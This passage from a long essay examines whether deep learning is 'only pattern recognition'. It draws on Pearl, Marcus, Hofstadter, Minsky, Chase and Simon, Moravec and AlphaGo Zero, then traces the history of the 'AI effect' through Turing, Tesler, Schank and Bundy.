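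Pearl therefore holds that nobody can derive the effects of an action from passive observation, "regardless of how big the data". Changing what the system optimises does not help if it still uses only the observed data. This puts deep learning on the lowest level, beside the curve fitting in textbook exercises. Pearl notes that the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche called it "function-fitting". In The Wall Street Journal's *AI Can’t Reason Why*, Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie similarly argued that programs that recognise faces in a crowd could not determine whether the rooster's crow makes the sun rise.

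Axios's *AI pioneer proposes new roadmap to intelligent machines* quotes Pearl as saying that deep learning has produced "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence". In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), Pearl was also "very impressed" that plain curve fitting had solved so many problems. The 2018 paper compares curve fitting to evolution, which took millions of years to give eagles and snakes superb eyes. Humans built telescopes in barely a thousand years, which Pearl attributes to their ability to imagine changes to the world before making them.

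Pearl has since changed position on part of this. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked for a reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Pearl admitted having to "reconsider my proof". The proof had assumed that the data were observations of the world. A language model trains on text, which contains statements about causes, including other people's answers to questions about interventions and counterfactuals. Pearl had given ChatGPT a puzzle in which a captain signals and two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had held fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT explained that the second soldier's shot would have been enough, and Pearl gave the answer an A+.

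Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model of its own, and predicted that it would need prompting from the start on a problem about inoculations with the same structure. In a later interview with Peterman, in *Turing Award Winner*, Pearl explained that language models do not break the rule about levels because they summarise models of the world that people have already written down. Pearl did not think a language model could pass the real test, which is to work out what causes cancer from raw records of patients and smoking, and from experiments it chooses itself, without reading any articles about it.

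This test is hard for people too. Almost everyone who knows that smoking causes cancer learned it from others, and Pearl told Peterman that a language model given raw data would be "in the same difficulty as you are". For Pearl, the remaining difference is that people are born with a rough causal model and a strong curiosity about how to control their surroundings.

Other researchers reject more of the original criticism. Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, argue that models such as GPT-4 have falsified Pearl's criticism of AI, though they still see value in giving machines a separate engine for causal reasoning. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues that ordinary probability can handle causal questions without special tools. That is a separate dispute, because even a purely probabilistic treatment of the barometer would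 need an assumption about what happens when somebody pushes the needle.

### Whether scale changes the kind

The argument that larger networks are not a different kind of thing because they are larger versions of the same thing is circular. But the critics can offer other reasons. Pearl's argument applies to any amount of observational data, and Marcus's networks failed on odd numbers at every size he tried.

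These reasons show only that more of the same kind of data will not help, which is a narrower claim than the argument's premise. A million more even numbers would not have helped Marcus's networks, but a few odd ones would have given them the missing information. Similarly, more barometer readings would not settle the causal question, but a record of what happened when people tampered with barometers would. Scaling up a neural network has usually meant changing its data as well. The step from digits to photographs added more kinds of variation, and the step from photographs to text added written explanations, which is why Pearl had to reconsider.

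Pearl places systems that learn by trial and error, such as game-playing programs, at "level one and three-fourths". They learn from their own interventions, so they can find out that one chess move works better than another. But in Pearl's view they cannot infer anything about a move they have never tried, or about the effect of combining two actions.

Lake and colleagues give defenders of deep learning another argument. If people learn new letters quickly because of what they had already learned, then a network with broad earlier training should learn them faster too. Engineers had already seen a modest version of this when they retrained photograph classifiers for new tasks with relatively few examples. Lake and colleagues wrote that future networks might acquire intuitive physics, causal reasoning and an understanding of other minds, either by design or from experience with related tasks.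 Their paper is therefore poor support for the third premise, although people often cite it for the conclusion.

The design of the networks has changed as well. A digit reader applies a fixed series of steps to a fixed number of pixels. In Microsoft's *AI Frontiers*, a podcast episode with the causal inference researchers Emre Kiciman and Amit Sharma, one speaker describes reconsidering after reading research showing that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, could in principle represent any computer program. The speaker added that nobody knew whether training would find such programs. Still, if a neural network can represent any program, we cannot conclude that a system only recognises patterns just because it is a neural network.

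The critics' best answer is that these are all possibilities, and that the missing abilities have been slow to arrive. Some people in the industry agree. *Fortune* reported in January 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, still listed learning from a few examples among the gaps in current systems, along with continual learning, long-term memory, reasoning and planning. It also reported that he gave even odds of human-level AI within the decade, though not from models built exactly like today's.

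### Whether the claim could be false

The claim that deep learning "only recognises patterns" sounds like a factual one, so some possible result should count against it. Each critic proposed, or at least implied, a test that a mere pattern recogniser should fail.

| Critic | What is missing | What would count against the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Barz | Invention and motive | A machine invents a game like chess, or a writing style of its own |
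| Marcus | Abstraction and open-ended inference | A system answers questions about any video, or learns one game faster because it knows another |
| Lake and colleagues | Models that explain | A system learns a letter from one example, or takes up a new goal in Frostbite without retraining |
| Pearl | Causes | A system works out causes from raw data and experiments of its own choosing |

The critics deserve credit for making testable predictions, but some of those predictions have already failed. In 2018 Marcus gave examples of questions that people can answer without any training, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and concluded that deep learning had little to offer for such problems. Chatbots built on deep learning now answer them easily. Pearl's claim that no learning machine in operation could handle new questions about interventions needed revising within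 five years.

The claim becomes empty when its holder treats every success as more pattern recognition. Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, calls this the "mimicry trap". People concede that the performance is real, then describe it as imitation or surface patterning so that it no longer counts as evidence. Gilestro sees the same move in debates about animal minds and in the eighteenth-century reception of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman whose poems some readers dismissed as imitation. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) objects in a similar way to calling language models "just next-token predictors", where a token is a word or a piece of one. The phrase describes what a model is trained to do but leaves open what it had to learn to do it well, and the paper argues that the word "just" needs further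 justification.

Critics can answer that the deflating description is sometimes correct and that tests can show when. A widely shared video credited DeepMind's network with realising that the best tactic in the game Breakout was to dig a tunnel through the wall. Marcus reports that a more efficient successor failed when researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle up or down a little or added a wall in the middle of the screen. Robin Jia and Percy Liang ran a similar test on sixteen programs that answered questions about a passage of text. Adding a distracting sentence, for instance about a fictional football victory, cut average accuracy from 75% to 36%. In Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), Marcus describes image classifiers that took an overturned school bus for a snowplow. Snow often appears around snowplows, but it is not part of what makes something a snowplow.

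In all three cases, changing a detail that should not have mattered showed that the system's success depended on it. Critics make a claim that could be false when they predict which change will break a system, but not when they wait to see what it can do and then call it pattern recognition.

The complaint is also much older than deep learning. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, finds the same sequence of early success, unexpected difficulty and philosophical criticism in three generations of AI research. In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that to match people at recognising patterns, a machine would have to separate essential features from inessential ones, use cues at the edge of awareness, take account of context, and see an individual case as typical. By that standard, matching people at pattern recognition would be a large achievement, so it matters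 whether "only pattern recognition" refers to the human ability or to what a digit reader does.

### Which networks the argument covers

The original argument is about networks that recognise faces, speech and road signs, and it is convincing for a network that does only one of these things. Such a network has a fixed set of outputs, no goals of its own, and middle layers that serve a single task. Most people would call it a specialised pattern recogniser without needing an argument about scale.

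Critics of deep learning often made narrower claims than that *deep learning* is specialised pattern recognition. Marcus's definition covers deep learning as people mainly used it in 2018, and in a footnote he sets aside other uses, such as generating images, as less popular and outside the article's scope. Lake and colleagues wrote that neural networks are compatible with model building, and that some neural network research in the 1980s was closer to it than the large classifiers of their own day. Barz's main examples are assistants and driving aids whose responses engineers wrote by hand.

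Defenders of the broad claim can reasonably reply that a language model is formally a classifier, like a digit reader, because it chooses the next token from a fixed vocabulary. It has tens of thousands of categories where the digit reader has ten. Marcus anticipated this argument, noting that a classifier's outputs could stand for words, positions on a Go board or almost anything else.

However, a model that chooses among 50,000 tokens a thousand times in a row can produce any of 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ texts (a number with about 4,700 digits), including mathematical proofs and working programs. Marcus argued in the same article that open-ended language should not be treated as classification, because the range of sentences and meanings is unlimited, and that deep learning was poorly suited to it. Either language models are classifiers and classification can do much more than Marcus allowed, or they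 are something else and the comparison with character readers does not apply to them.

The word "specialised", as Bender uses it, raises a separate problem because it describes a digit reader much better than a language model. The same is true of the label "narrow". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the habit of ranking minds and machines on a single scale, which places "narrow" AI below people, even when it outperforms them, because it can do only a few things.

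Most recent critics no longer rely on the argument that deep learning systems are narrow. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), by robotics researchers at Brown University, accepts that language models have, by many measures, passed Alan Turing's test of imitating a person in conversation, but argues that something profound is still missing. In January 2026, Pearl explained to the podcaster Sam Harris, in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, why he thinks language models will not lead to general intelligence. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in February 2026, answers yes. Both sides are debating how systems with a very wide range of abilities compare with people, which is a very different question from whether a machine that reads postcodes is intelligent.

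## The view that recognition is central to intelligence

Several founders of AI thought recognition was a major part of thinking, contrary to what people assume when they say that a program does "only" pattern recognition. Minsky's 1961 survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, divided its problems into five areas: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who disagreed with Minsky about much else, also counted pattern recognition among the field's four main areas in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965).

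### Why a problem solver has to recognise things

Minsky argued that a program that can check whether an answer is right can in principle solve the problem by trying every possible answer. In practice this takes far too long. Chess, for example, has some 10¹²⁰ paths through the game. A program therefore needs methods that cut the search down, and since each method suits only some problems, it needs a way to choose between them. "We have to recognize what kind of thing it is," Minsky wrote. A student who recognizes that an equation is quadratic, for instance, knows which formula to use.

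Learning also requires recognition. A program that merely records past situations can use those records only when exactly the same situation comes up again, which is rare. Recognition connects a new situation to an old one that resembles it in some useful way.

On this account, recognition is involved at every step of solving a problem. But Minsky never claimed that recognition was the whole of intelligence, and he expected an intelligent machine to need "a variety of different mechanisms" arranged in hierarchies.

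### Pandemonium

Minsky's survey also covers Pandemonium, a design that Oliver Selfridge of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory proposed in the late 1950s. It consists of many small programs, called "demons", that all work at once. In Minsky's version, the data demons at the bottom each look for one property of the image. The cognitive demons above them, one for each letter, add up the evidence for their letter and shriek more loudly the more they find. A decision demon at the top picks the loudest.

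Suppose the demons have to read a hastily written capital A whose two sides do not quite meet at the top. The table gives invented figures for how often each letter has each property.

| Property | In this image? | A | H | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal stroke | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sides lean together | yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Closed loop | no | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the three letters are equally common, each cognitive demon multiplies the probabilities that its letter has the properties the data demons found, using 1 minus the probability for any property that is missing. The result is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162 for the A demon, 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 for the H demon, and only 0.003 for the O demon. A is chosen despite its missing loop because no single property can rule out a letter.

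The machine can learn these figures by raising a connection's weight when a letter has the property and lowering it when the letter lacks it. Selfridge also wanted the machine to find its own properties. It would start with a few operations on images, such as keeping only the corners, and combine them into random sequences, each ending with a count of the remaining points. It would then try the sequences on labelled A's and O's, discard those that gave similar counts for both letters, and build new ones resembling the useful ones. Deep networks later pursued the same aim of learning features, but by a different procedure.

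Minsky saw two weaknesses. First, multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the properties are independent within each letter, and a version without that assumption would need 2ⁿ units for n properties. Second, a fixed list of properties cannot describe complex arrangements. A machine should be able to report that a scene contains a chair and a table, or that a circle sits above a triangle inside a box. Minsky thought this required a program that divides a scene into parts, describes each part, and then does the same with the parts of those parts.

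### What is the letter A?

Minsky saw printed characters as the clear-cut case of recognition, because every printed letter comes from a fixed prototype, the die that made the type. Hofstadter's 1982 essay on letterforms addressed a much larger problem. The essay replied to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, whose Metafont program draws letters from numerical settings, such as the width of a serif. Knuth had demonstrated the program by printing Psalm 23 with 28 settings that changed slightly from one character to the next, so the type gradually shifted from an old-fashioned style to a modern one.

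Hofstadter asked whether one machine with adjustable settings could produce every possible A, and printed 56 capital A's from a catalogue of typefaces to show why he doubted it. The A in a typeface called Stop seems to be neither closed at the top nor open at the bottom, so a definition based on those features would exclude it. Other A's have no crossbar, or several. A designer can always add a setting to cover an odd case after seeing it, but another designer will then draw an A that the new setting does not cover.

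Hofstadter pointed out that producing A's is easy. A program that prints every possible pattern of dots will eventually print every A, along with every other letter and picture. It is very hard to write a second program that keeps the A's and rejects everything else.

He himself proposed that people see letters in terms of "roles". A crossbar is a role, and a stroke can fill it well, badly or hardly at all. Each role scores the candidates for it, much as a cognitive demon does. But several letters share the same roles, and each letter is partly defined by the letters it could be mistaken for. For example, a T becomes a t if its upright pokes even slightly through the bar.

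Hofstadter later claimed that a program as flexible with letterforms as people are would need general intelligence. The 1982 essay doesn't go that far, but it contains most of the reasoning. Designers borrow from anything they have seen, and readers have to recognize the letters that result. Hofstadter compares this with the law, where no set of statutes covers every case, so the system relies on jurors to apply their whole experience to new ones. If reading an unfamiliar A can draw on anything a person knows, a program with information only about letters will sometimes fail.

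The argument is weakest at "can draw on". A reader might recognise an A made of broken glass from its shape alone, without thinking about glass. Hofstadter showed convincingly that a short list of geometric rules is not enough to recognise letters, but a network with millions of learned weights might manage it without general intelligence. His comparison with Gödel's theorem, which shows that no consistent formal system of sufficient power can prove every truth about arithmetic, does not put people ahead of machines either. He called it a metaphor, and said that no finite entity, living or mechanical, could produce all the A's and nothing else. *Why Meta-Font Struck a Nerve* (Zender, 2026) introduces a reprint of Hofstadter's essay as an account of how machines are limited by being machines. This is a misreading, because Hofstadter wrote that a program to design typefaces was possible and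 would have tastes of its own.

The argument shows why office software is poor evidence about recognition in general. OCR mostly handles typefaces designed to be easy to read, and the postal and cheque readers could also rely on a list of valid addresses or a grammar of amounts. Hofstadter and McGraw (1993), in *Letter Spirit*, complained that AI had mostly treated the versions of a letter as variants of one underlying shape, though that is a sensible approach for a bank. According to Dexter Sinister (2012), in *Letter & Spirit*, the linguist Geoffrey Sampson made a similar point in 1983, that letterforms can be a closed system or an open-ended one, depending on what you are after. Everyday OCR solved the closed version, so its success doesn't show that character recognition in general is easy.

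Letter recognition stays open-ended even when the letters are drastically simplified. Hofstadter and McGraw restricted letters to short straight segments joining neighbouring points on a grid of 21 points. The grid allows 56 segments, which can form 2⁵⁶ (about 7 × 10¹⁶) shapes. People had already designed hundreds of versions of each letter on this grid. Changing one segment at a time can turn an e into a z and then into an a, so a program that counted matching segments would do no better than the template matcher that mistook an I for an L.

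### Chess masters

Chess, unlike reading letters, seems to depend on calculation, and early AI researchers treated it as a search problem. Dreyfus reported that the program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960. He thought human players did something other than search through moves faster or more cleverly. Simon later produced some of the best evidence for a similar view.

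In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon tested a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at a position from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, and then tried to rebuild it from memory. On the first try, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

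So the master did not simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon timed the players putting the pieces back and found that pieces went down in quick bursts separated by pauses of more than about two seconds. They took each burst to be a "chunk", a familiar group such as a castled king with the pawns in front of it. The master's chunks were larger. Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows about 50,000 such patterns, comparable with the number of words a good reader recognises.

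Three players is a tiny sample, and Simon and Fernand Gobet later found that stronger players do keep a small advantage on random boards. A larger limitation is that the experiment tested how well players remember positions, not how they choose moves. Chase and Simon proposed that a familiar pattern also brings to mind the moves that usually go with it, so the master considers good moves first and never looks at most of the bad ones. This applies Minsky's argument for recognition to people. In 1992 Simon extended the explanation to all expertise, calling intuition "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A doctor who suspects a disease at first sight would be recognising a familiar pattern, as the chess master does.

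### Moravec's paradox

People rate recognition below chess and algebra, which may seem odd if it is so important. One explanation is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's skill at perception and movement was difficult or impossible.

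Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to build elaborate machinery for both, which runs without our noticing. Moravec estimated that abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It feels hard because we are bad at it, and it may need relatively little machinery. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it takes.

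The history of the field fits this view fairly well. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but sorting photographs into 1,000 categories was still a research problem fifteen years later. Reading fits less easily, because people have been writing for only about 5,000 years, but it presumably uses the older machinery for recognising objects.

Critics doubt that the paradox is a law. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has said that it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on and does not predict which will turn out to be easy. Newell had already called the idea a myth in 1983. Even if Moravec was right, the paradox shows that perception is complicated, and a complicated process, such as digestion, need not be intelligent. It does show, however, that a toddler's ability to recognize things is a bad reason for calling recognition unintelligent.

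### Prediction as intelligence

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, goes further in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), arguing that intelligence consists of prediction. Recognition and prediction are closely related. A reader who recognizes the word in "recogn_tion" can predict the missing letter, and a listener who recognizes a proverb can predict how it ends.

One of his reasons is that living things survive by anticipating what will happen to them. Even a bacterium that swims towards a rising concentration of sugar is in effect predicting that there is more ahead. For social animals, the hardest things to predict are other animals that are predicting them in turn, which would favour ever larger brains. His other main reason is that language models trained to predict text turned out to be able to translate, do sums and answer questions about what a character in a story believes.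 In hindsight this is less surprising, because the best way to predict the last line of a worked sum is to do the sum.

The evidence from language models is stronger than the evidence from evolution, because a trait that helps animals survive, such as teeth, need not be the essence of intelligence.

The claim that intelligence is prediction also depends on what "prediction" covers. Agüera y Arcas defines intelligence as the ability to model, predict and influence one's own future. A creature that has to influence its future needs to predict the results of its own actions, and Pearl's barometer example showed that past records are not enough for that. If "prediction" includes predicting those results, the claim is quite plausible, but it then gives little reason to call a system intelligent if it has only learned from records.

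### Whether recognition is enough

A person can accept nearly all of this and still object that recognition is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient, because search, planning and invention seem to be needed too.

Minsky made the objection precise. He argued that a machine that can always tell which of two attempts is better is no improvement over trying everything unless it also has some way of deciding what to try next. Hofstadter's two programs, one that prints every pattern and one that keeps the A's, show the problem. A black-and-white grid of only 20 by 20 dots allows 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10¹²⁰, which matches Minsky's figure for the paths through a game of chess. A perfect recogniser of A's attached to that printer would take practically forever to find its first A.

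Proponents of this view reply that recognition can suggest what to try next as well as judge what has been tried. In Chase and Simon's account, a chess master sees a position, a few moves come to mind, and the master imagines the position after each move and recognises it as good or bad. Planning several moves ahead would then mean repeating this process on imagined boards.

Go programs allow a rough measurement of how much recognition contributes to skilled play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaGo Zero, which combines a neural network that suggests moves and judges positions with a search procedure that uses the network repeatedly. Playing the network's first choice with no search gave a rating of 3,055, close to that of the 2015 program that had beaten the European champion. With search, the rating was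 5,185. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a gap of 2,130 points means that the weaker side wins about one game in 200,000.

Both sides can use these figures. A good recogniser played Go at a professional level by looking at each position once, without search, which would have astonished the researchers of 1961. But search made it far stronger, and search is a procedure written by people, with rules for which position to examine next and a memory of the results so far.

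Recognition can also absorb the results of search. AlphaGo Zero improved by training its network to predict the moves its own search had preferred, so the network could later find in one step moves that had once taken many. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), by Anian Ruoss and colleagues, also at DeepMind, applied this idea to chess on a large scale. Without looking ahead, their network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. It had learned from some 15 billion judgements by Stockfish, a chess program that searches very deeply, so its skill still depended on earlier search.

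Hofstadter and McGraw planned a program that would see a few letters in a new style and design the rest of the alphabet to match. It was to have four parts: the Imaginer would play with ideas for a letter, the Drafter would draw it, the Examiner would check which letter it looked like, and the Adjudicator would judge whether it suited the style. The cycle would repeat until the result was good enough. They contrasted this with DAFFODIL, an earlier program that made new typefaces by replacing each stroke with a curlicue a person had drawn. DAFFODIL could not check whether its A looked like an A or whether it was ugly. Hofstadter and McGraw held that a program cannot be creative without recognition, although only two of their program's four parts, the Examiner and the Adjudicator, were meant to do the recognizing.

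The claim that thinking is recognition applied repeatedly depends on what "repeatedly" includes. Someone who multiplies 47 by 68 on paper recognises that 7 times 8 is 56 and makes other small recognitions like it, but also has to write down the 6, carry the 5 and take the steps in the right order. If remembering intermediate results and choosing the next step also count as recognition, no machine could ever be evidence that recognition is insufficient, and the claim becomes as empty as the objection it was meant to answer, that machines are "only" recognising patterns.

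Hofstadter had long thought that a mind depends on loops, in which a system perceives its own activity and responds to it. In the 2023 interview *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he found it deeply counterintuitive that impressive thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction. Signals in a language model do travel one way within a single step, but the model adds each token it produces to its input for the next step, so a long answer takes it through this loop hundreds or thousands of times.

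## The view that techniques lose the name AI once they work

According to believers in the "AI effect", people change their minds about which tasks require intelligence, and do so for a bad reason. Gonçalves defines the effect in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) as the tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence until a machine succeeds at it, and then to decide that it does not. Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) gives the example of handwriting recognition, which people decided had never been AI after it became a useful product.

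### Where the idea comes from

Alan Turing described something similar in a 1948 report, before the field had a name. He wrote that whether we regard a thing as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Someone who can explain and predict a machine's behaviour has "little temptation to imagine intelligence", while someone who has not worked out its rules may think it intelligent. Gonçalves thinks this is one reason Turing wanted ordinary people to judge his later conversation test, because experts would be too ready to explain away the machine's behaviour.

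Joseph Weizenbaum, who later wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, made the same observation more cynically in a 1962 article, which *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes. He described observers who work out how a program operates and then call its behaviour "merely mechanical". On this reasoning, an AI programmer sets out to fool people for a while. Weizenbaum proposed measuring success by multiplying the share of observers fooled by the time they take to catch on, so a program that fools half its audience for ten minutes scores the same as one that fools a tenth for fifty minutes.

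The best-known version is "Tesler's theorem", usually quoted as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) made it famous. In *CV*, a list of his own sayings and coinages, Tesler corrects the wording to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", which he said around 1970. His original is about people who define humanity partly by its unique intelligence, and who therefore have to find another word for whatever a machine or an animal can do, while the popular version is about the name of a research field.

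Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979), describes critics who responded to each new success, such as a program that played good checkers, by saying that this was not thinking. In the 2004 edition, she called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes and leave its researchers with the unsolved problems. In an essay for the website Edge, she attributed the long argument over thinking machines to a social definition of thinking, held by intellectuals who based their identity mainly on their intelligence.

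Two other familiar quotations come from a March 2002 article by Jennifer Kahn in *Wired*. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, said of AI that "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical". Martha Pollack of the University of Michigan complained that people come to see the solution to an AI problem as "just another computer system". Chuck Thorpe, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already made both points to Janega (2000), saying that people stop considering something AI once it works and that it becomes its own field once researchers understand it.

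These remarks do not all describe the same thing.

| Speaker | What has to happen | What people then withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1948 | An observer can explain and predict the behaviour | Intelligence |
| Tesler, about 1970 | A machine does the task | Intelligence |
| McCorduck, 1979 | Somebody gets a computer to do the task | Thinking |
| Thorpe, 2000 | The technique works, or researchers understand it | The name AI |
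| Brooks, 2002 | Researchers figure out how it is possible | The sense of magic |
| Pollack, 2002 | Researchers solve the problem | The name AI |

For a traditional chess program, it makes little difference whether a technique loses the name AI when it succeeds or when people understand it, because somebody had to write out the rules to make the program work. The difference matters a great deal for large neural networks, because engineers know the training procedure but cannot say in much detail how the trained network does what it does. Chatbots work and people still call them AI, which fits Turing's version better than Pollack's.

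The effect can also apply to methods that ordinary users never see. Packt's *Always one step ahead*, a chapter in a programming book, gives the example of A* search, which finds a short route by always extending the path with the lowest total of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. It was a new AI technique in the 1960s, and programmers now treat it as a standard algorithm for finding paths in games.

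### Schank's three reasons

Schank gave the fullest explanation of the effect in a 1991 article. He had been showing sponsors educational software that his laboratory considered AI, and they kept asking "Where's the AI?" He thought they might hold what he called the "gee whiz" view, that any task no machine has done before must be AI. Character readers and chess programs had once counted as AI on this view. To show that the field itself had counted character readers, he cited the 1987 *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, whose entry on the subject described reading text by computer as "an AI topic for more than 25 years". By 1991, he wrote, both kinds of program had stopped being called AI because they worked.

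Schank gave three reasons why techniques stop being called AI once they work. People get used to what computers can do. They also confuse getting a machine to do something intelligent with building a model of human intelligence, and a character reader is clearly not such a model. Finally, most of the work of turning a prototype into a reliable product looks like ordinary software engineering, even to the programmers doing it.

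The last of these reasons came from experience. In 1976 Schank's students built SAM, a slow program that summarised and answered questions about a few newspaper stories. Nobody asked where the AI was, because nobody had seen anything like it. A faster successor, FRUMP, handled about 75% of the stories in some fifty subject areas. Schank's company then built ATRANS, which read messages about international bank transfers. ATRANS took about thirty person-years on top of the earlier research, much of it spent on details such as the abbreviations of bank names. It covered a far narrower subject than FRUMP, but banks used it. Its programmers complained, with some justification, that they had been hired to do AI and were not doing any.

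These reasons are good explanations of why people stop using the name, but poor justifications for doing so. Fading surprise concerns the audience, and tedious engineering concerns how people made the program, which would behave the same if they had enjoyed the work. Only the second reason, that the program does not work as a human mind does, concerns the program itself, and it was equally true before the program worked.

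### Whether a method would scale up

Schank preferred to ask whether a method that solved a small problem would also solve the larger problem behind it. He said that AI researchers had always asked this, usually without writing it down. He therefore excluded from AI the Yale program that matched ten spoken numbers with stored prototypes, since any method that worked would do if the only aim was to recognise ten words.

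Covering all of English would take hundreds of thousands of prototypes, but words that sound alike are a worse problem than the number of comparisons. Four of the ten words, "one", "two", "four" and "eight", sound the same as the common words "won", "to", "for" and "ate". This doesn't matter if a program only has to recognize numbers, but a program that has to recognize any English word cannot tell "two" from "to" by sound, however good its prototypes, and has to use the rest of the sentence. This is a strong argument for Schank's view in 1974 that speech recognition would need predictions drawn from an understanding of language.

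By 1991 Schank was less confident. Computers had improved so much that he could imagine a program that stored every English word and compared each sound with all of them. He declined to say whether it would be AI. His test depends on a guess about how far a method will go, and the guess may be wrong.

Schank applied the same test to SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program that followed typed English instructions about toy blocks. By Schank's count, it worked on 31 sentences. A programmer could match that performance in a day by storing the sentences with their responses, so performance alone could not make SHRDLU AI. People thought it was AI because they believed Winograd's method would extend to more sentences. Schank never believed this, but he still counted SHRDLU as AI because it contained AI ideas, even though they were wrong. This exception weakens the test considerably, since it is hard to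 say what makes an idea an AI idea except that AI researchers had it.

The test works well on digit readers. A program that stores one template for each of the ten digits would need templates for about a hundred characters in thousands of typefaces to read whole pages of text, and handwriting would add new shapes with every writer. Some characters also look identical, as a zero and a capital O often do, so the program would have the same problem as the word recogniser with "two" and "to". Schank would presumably say that this program is not AI. The 1989 network for reading ZIP codes did the same job by a method that later extended to cheques and photographs, so it passes the test even if both programs give the same answers on the ten digits.

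Nobody could have known this in 1989, and Schank might well have guessed wrong. His list of mistaken ideas about AI includes the "magic bullet", the hope that a machine could become intelligent by connecting things efficiently, without explicitly representing any of them. He suspected that "some connectionists", as people then called neural network researchers, held this view. It fairly describes what neural networks later did with photographs and text, although people still dispute whether the result is intelligent.

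Schank's test also conflicts with the AI effect. A method that extends to larger problems still does so after a company turns it into a dull product. Someone who applied the test consistently would stop calling a method AI only if it turned out not to extend, never because it had succeeded. Schank came close to saying this himself. He called it popular wisdom that AI kills its own successes, and thought the truth about chess was more subtle.

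### A definition that always shifts

Schank had raised a related problem eight years earlier in *The Current State Of AI*, where he considered defining AI as getting machines to do what only people had done before. Once a computer has done something, it is no longer uniquely human, and so no longer AI. In his reply, *The Nature of AI*, Bundy (1983) agreed that the definition was unsatisfactory because it always shifts. Under such a definition, a digit reader would be AI when it first worked and would stop being AI soon afterwards, although its program had not changed. An identical reader that another laboratory built a year later would never have been AI.

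In the same 1983 article, Schank proposed that a program is not AI unless it learns from its own experience. Bundy objected that this excluded almost everything AI researchers had done, and that people cannot communicate if they give words whatever meaning they like. Schank accepted the first point in 1991, writing that by this definition nobody had yet done any AI. Even a trained digit reader would not count as AI if its weights stayed fixed once the post office began using it.

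Bundy's alternative was to define mainstream AI as the study of "computational techniques which have the potential for exhibiting intelligent behavior". He compared it with applied mathematics, which studies the parts of mathematics that can model physical phenomena. Calculus remained mathematics when engineers used it, and by the same reasoning A* search would remain an AI technique. But Bundy's definition contains the word "intelligent", so if people decide that finding a route was never intelligent behaviour, A* again does not count as AI. Tesler's original remark was about this word, and no definition of AI that relies on it can be fully stable.

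### Chess

Chess is the standard example of the AI effect, but the timing of objections to it does not fit that account very well. According to Gonçalves, Turing was content with chess as a first test of machine intelligence until 1949, when the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi pressed him to consider language. They were unimpressed by chess because it follows fixed rules. They could hardly have been reacting to a machine's success, because no computer had yet played a full game.

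Bolter (1984), writing in *Daedalus*, reported that chess programs could defeat any amateur, but that AI programmers already found chess "too mechanical and specialized". They had therefore lost interest in the game thirteen years before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Schank's explanation was that chess programs no longer helped answer the questions that had made chess interesting. Newell and Simon had worked on chess hoping to find general methods of solving problems. A program that searches rapidly through huge numbers of moves reveals little about how people play, and Schank thought it revealed nothing about other problems either. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), an earlier paper by Gonçalves, recounts a similar disappointment that computer chess owed its success mostly to computing power rather than thinking. McCarthy compared computer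 chess with what genetics might have become if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing.

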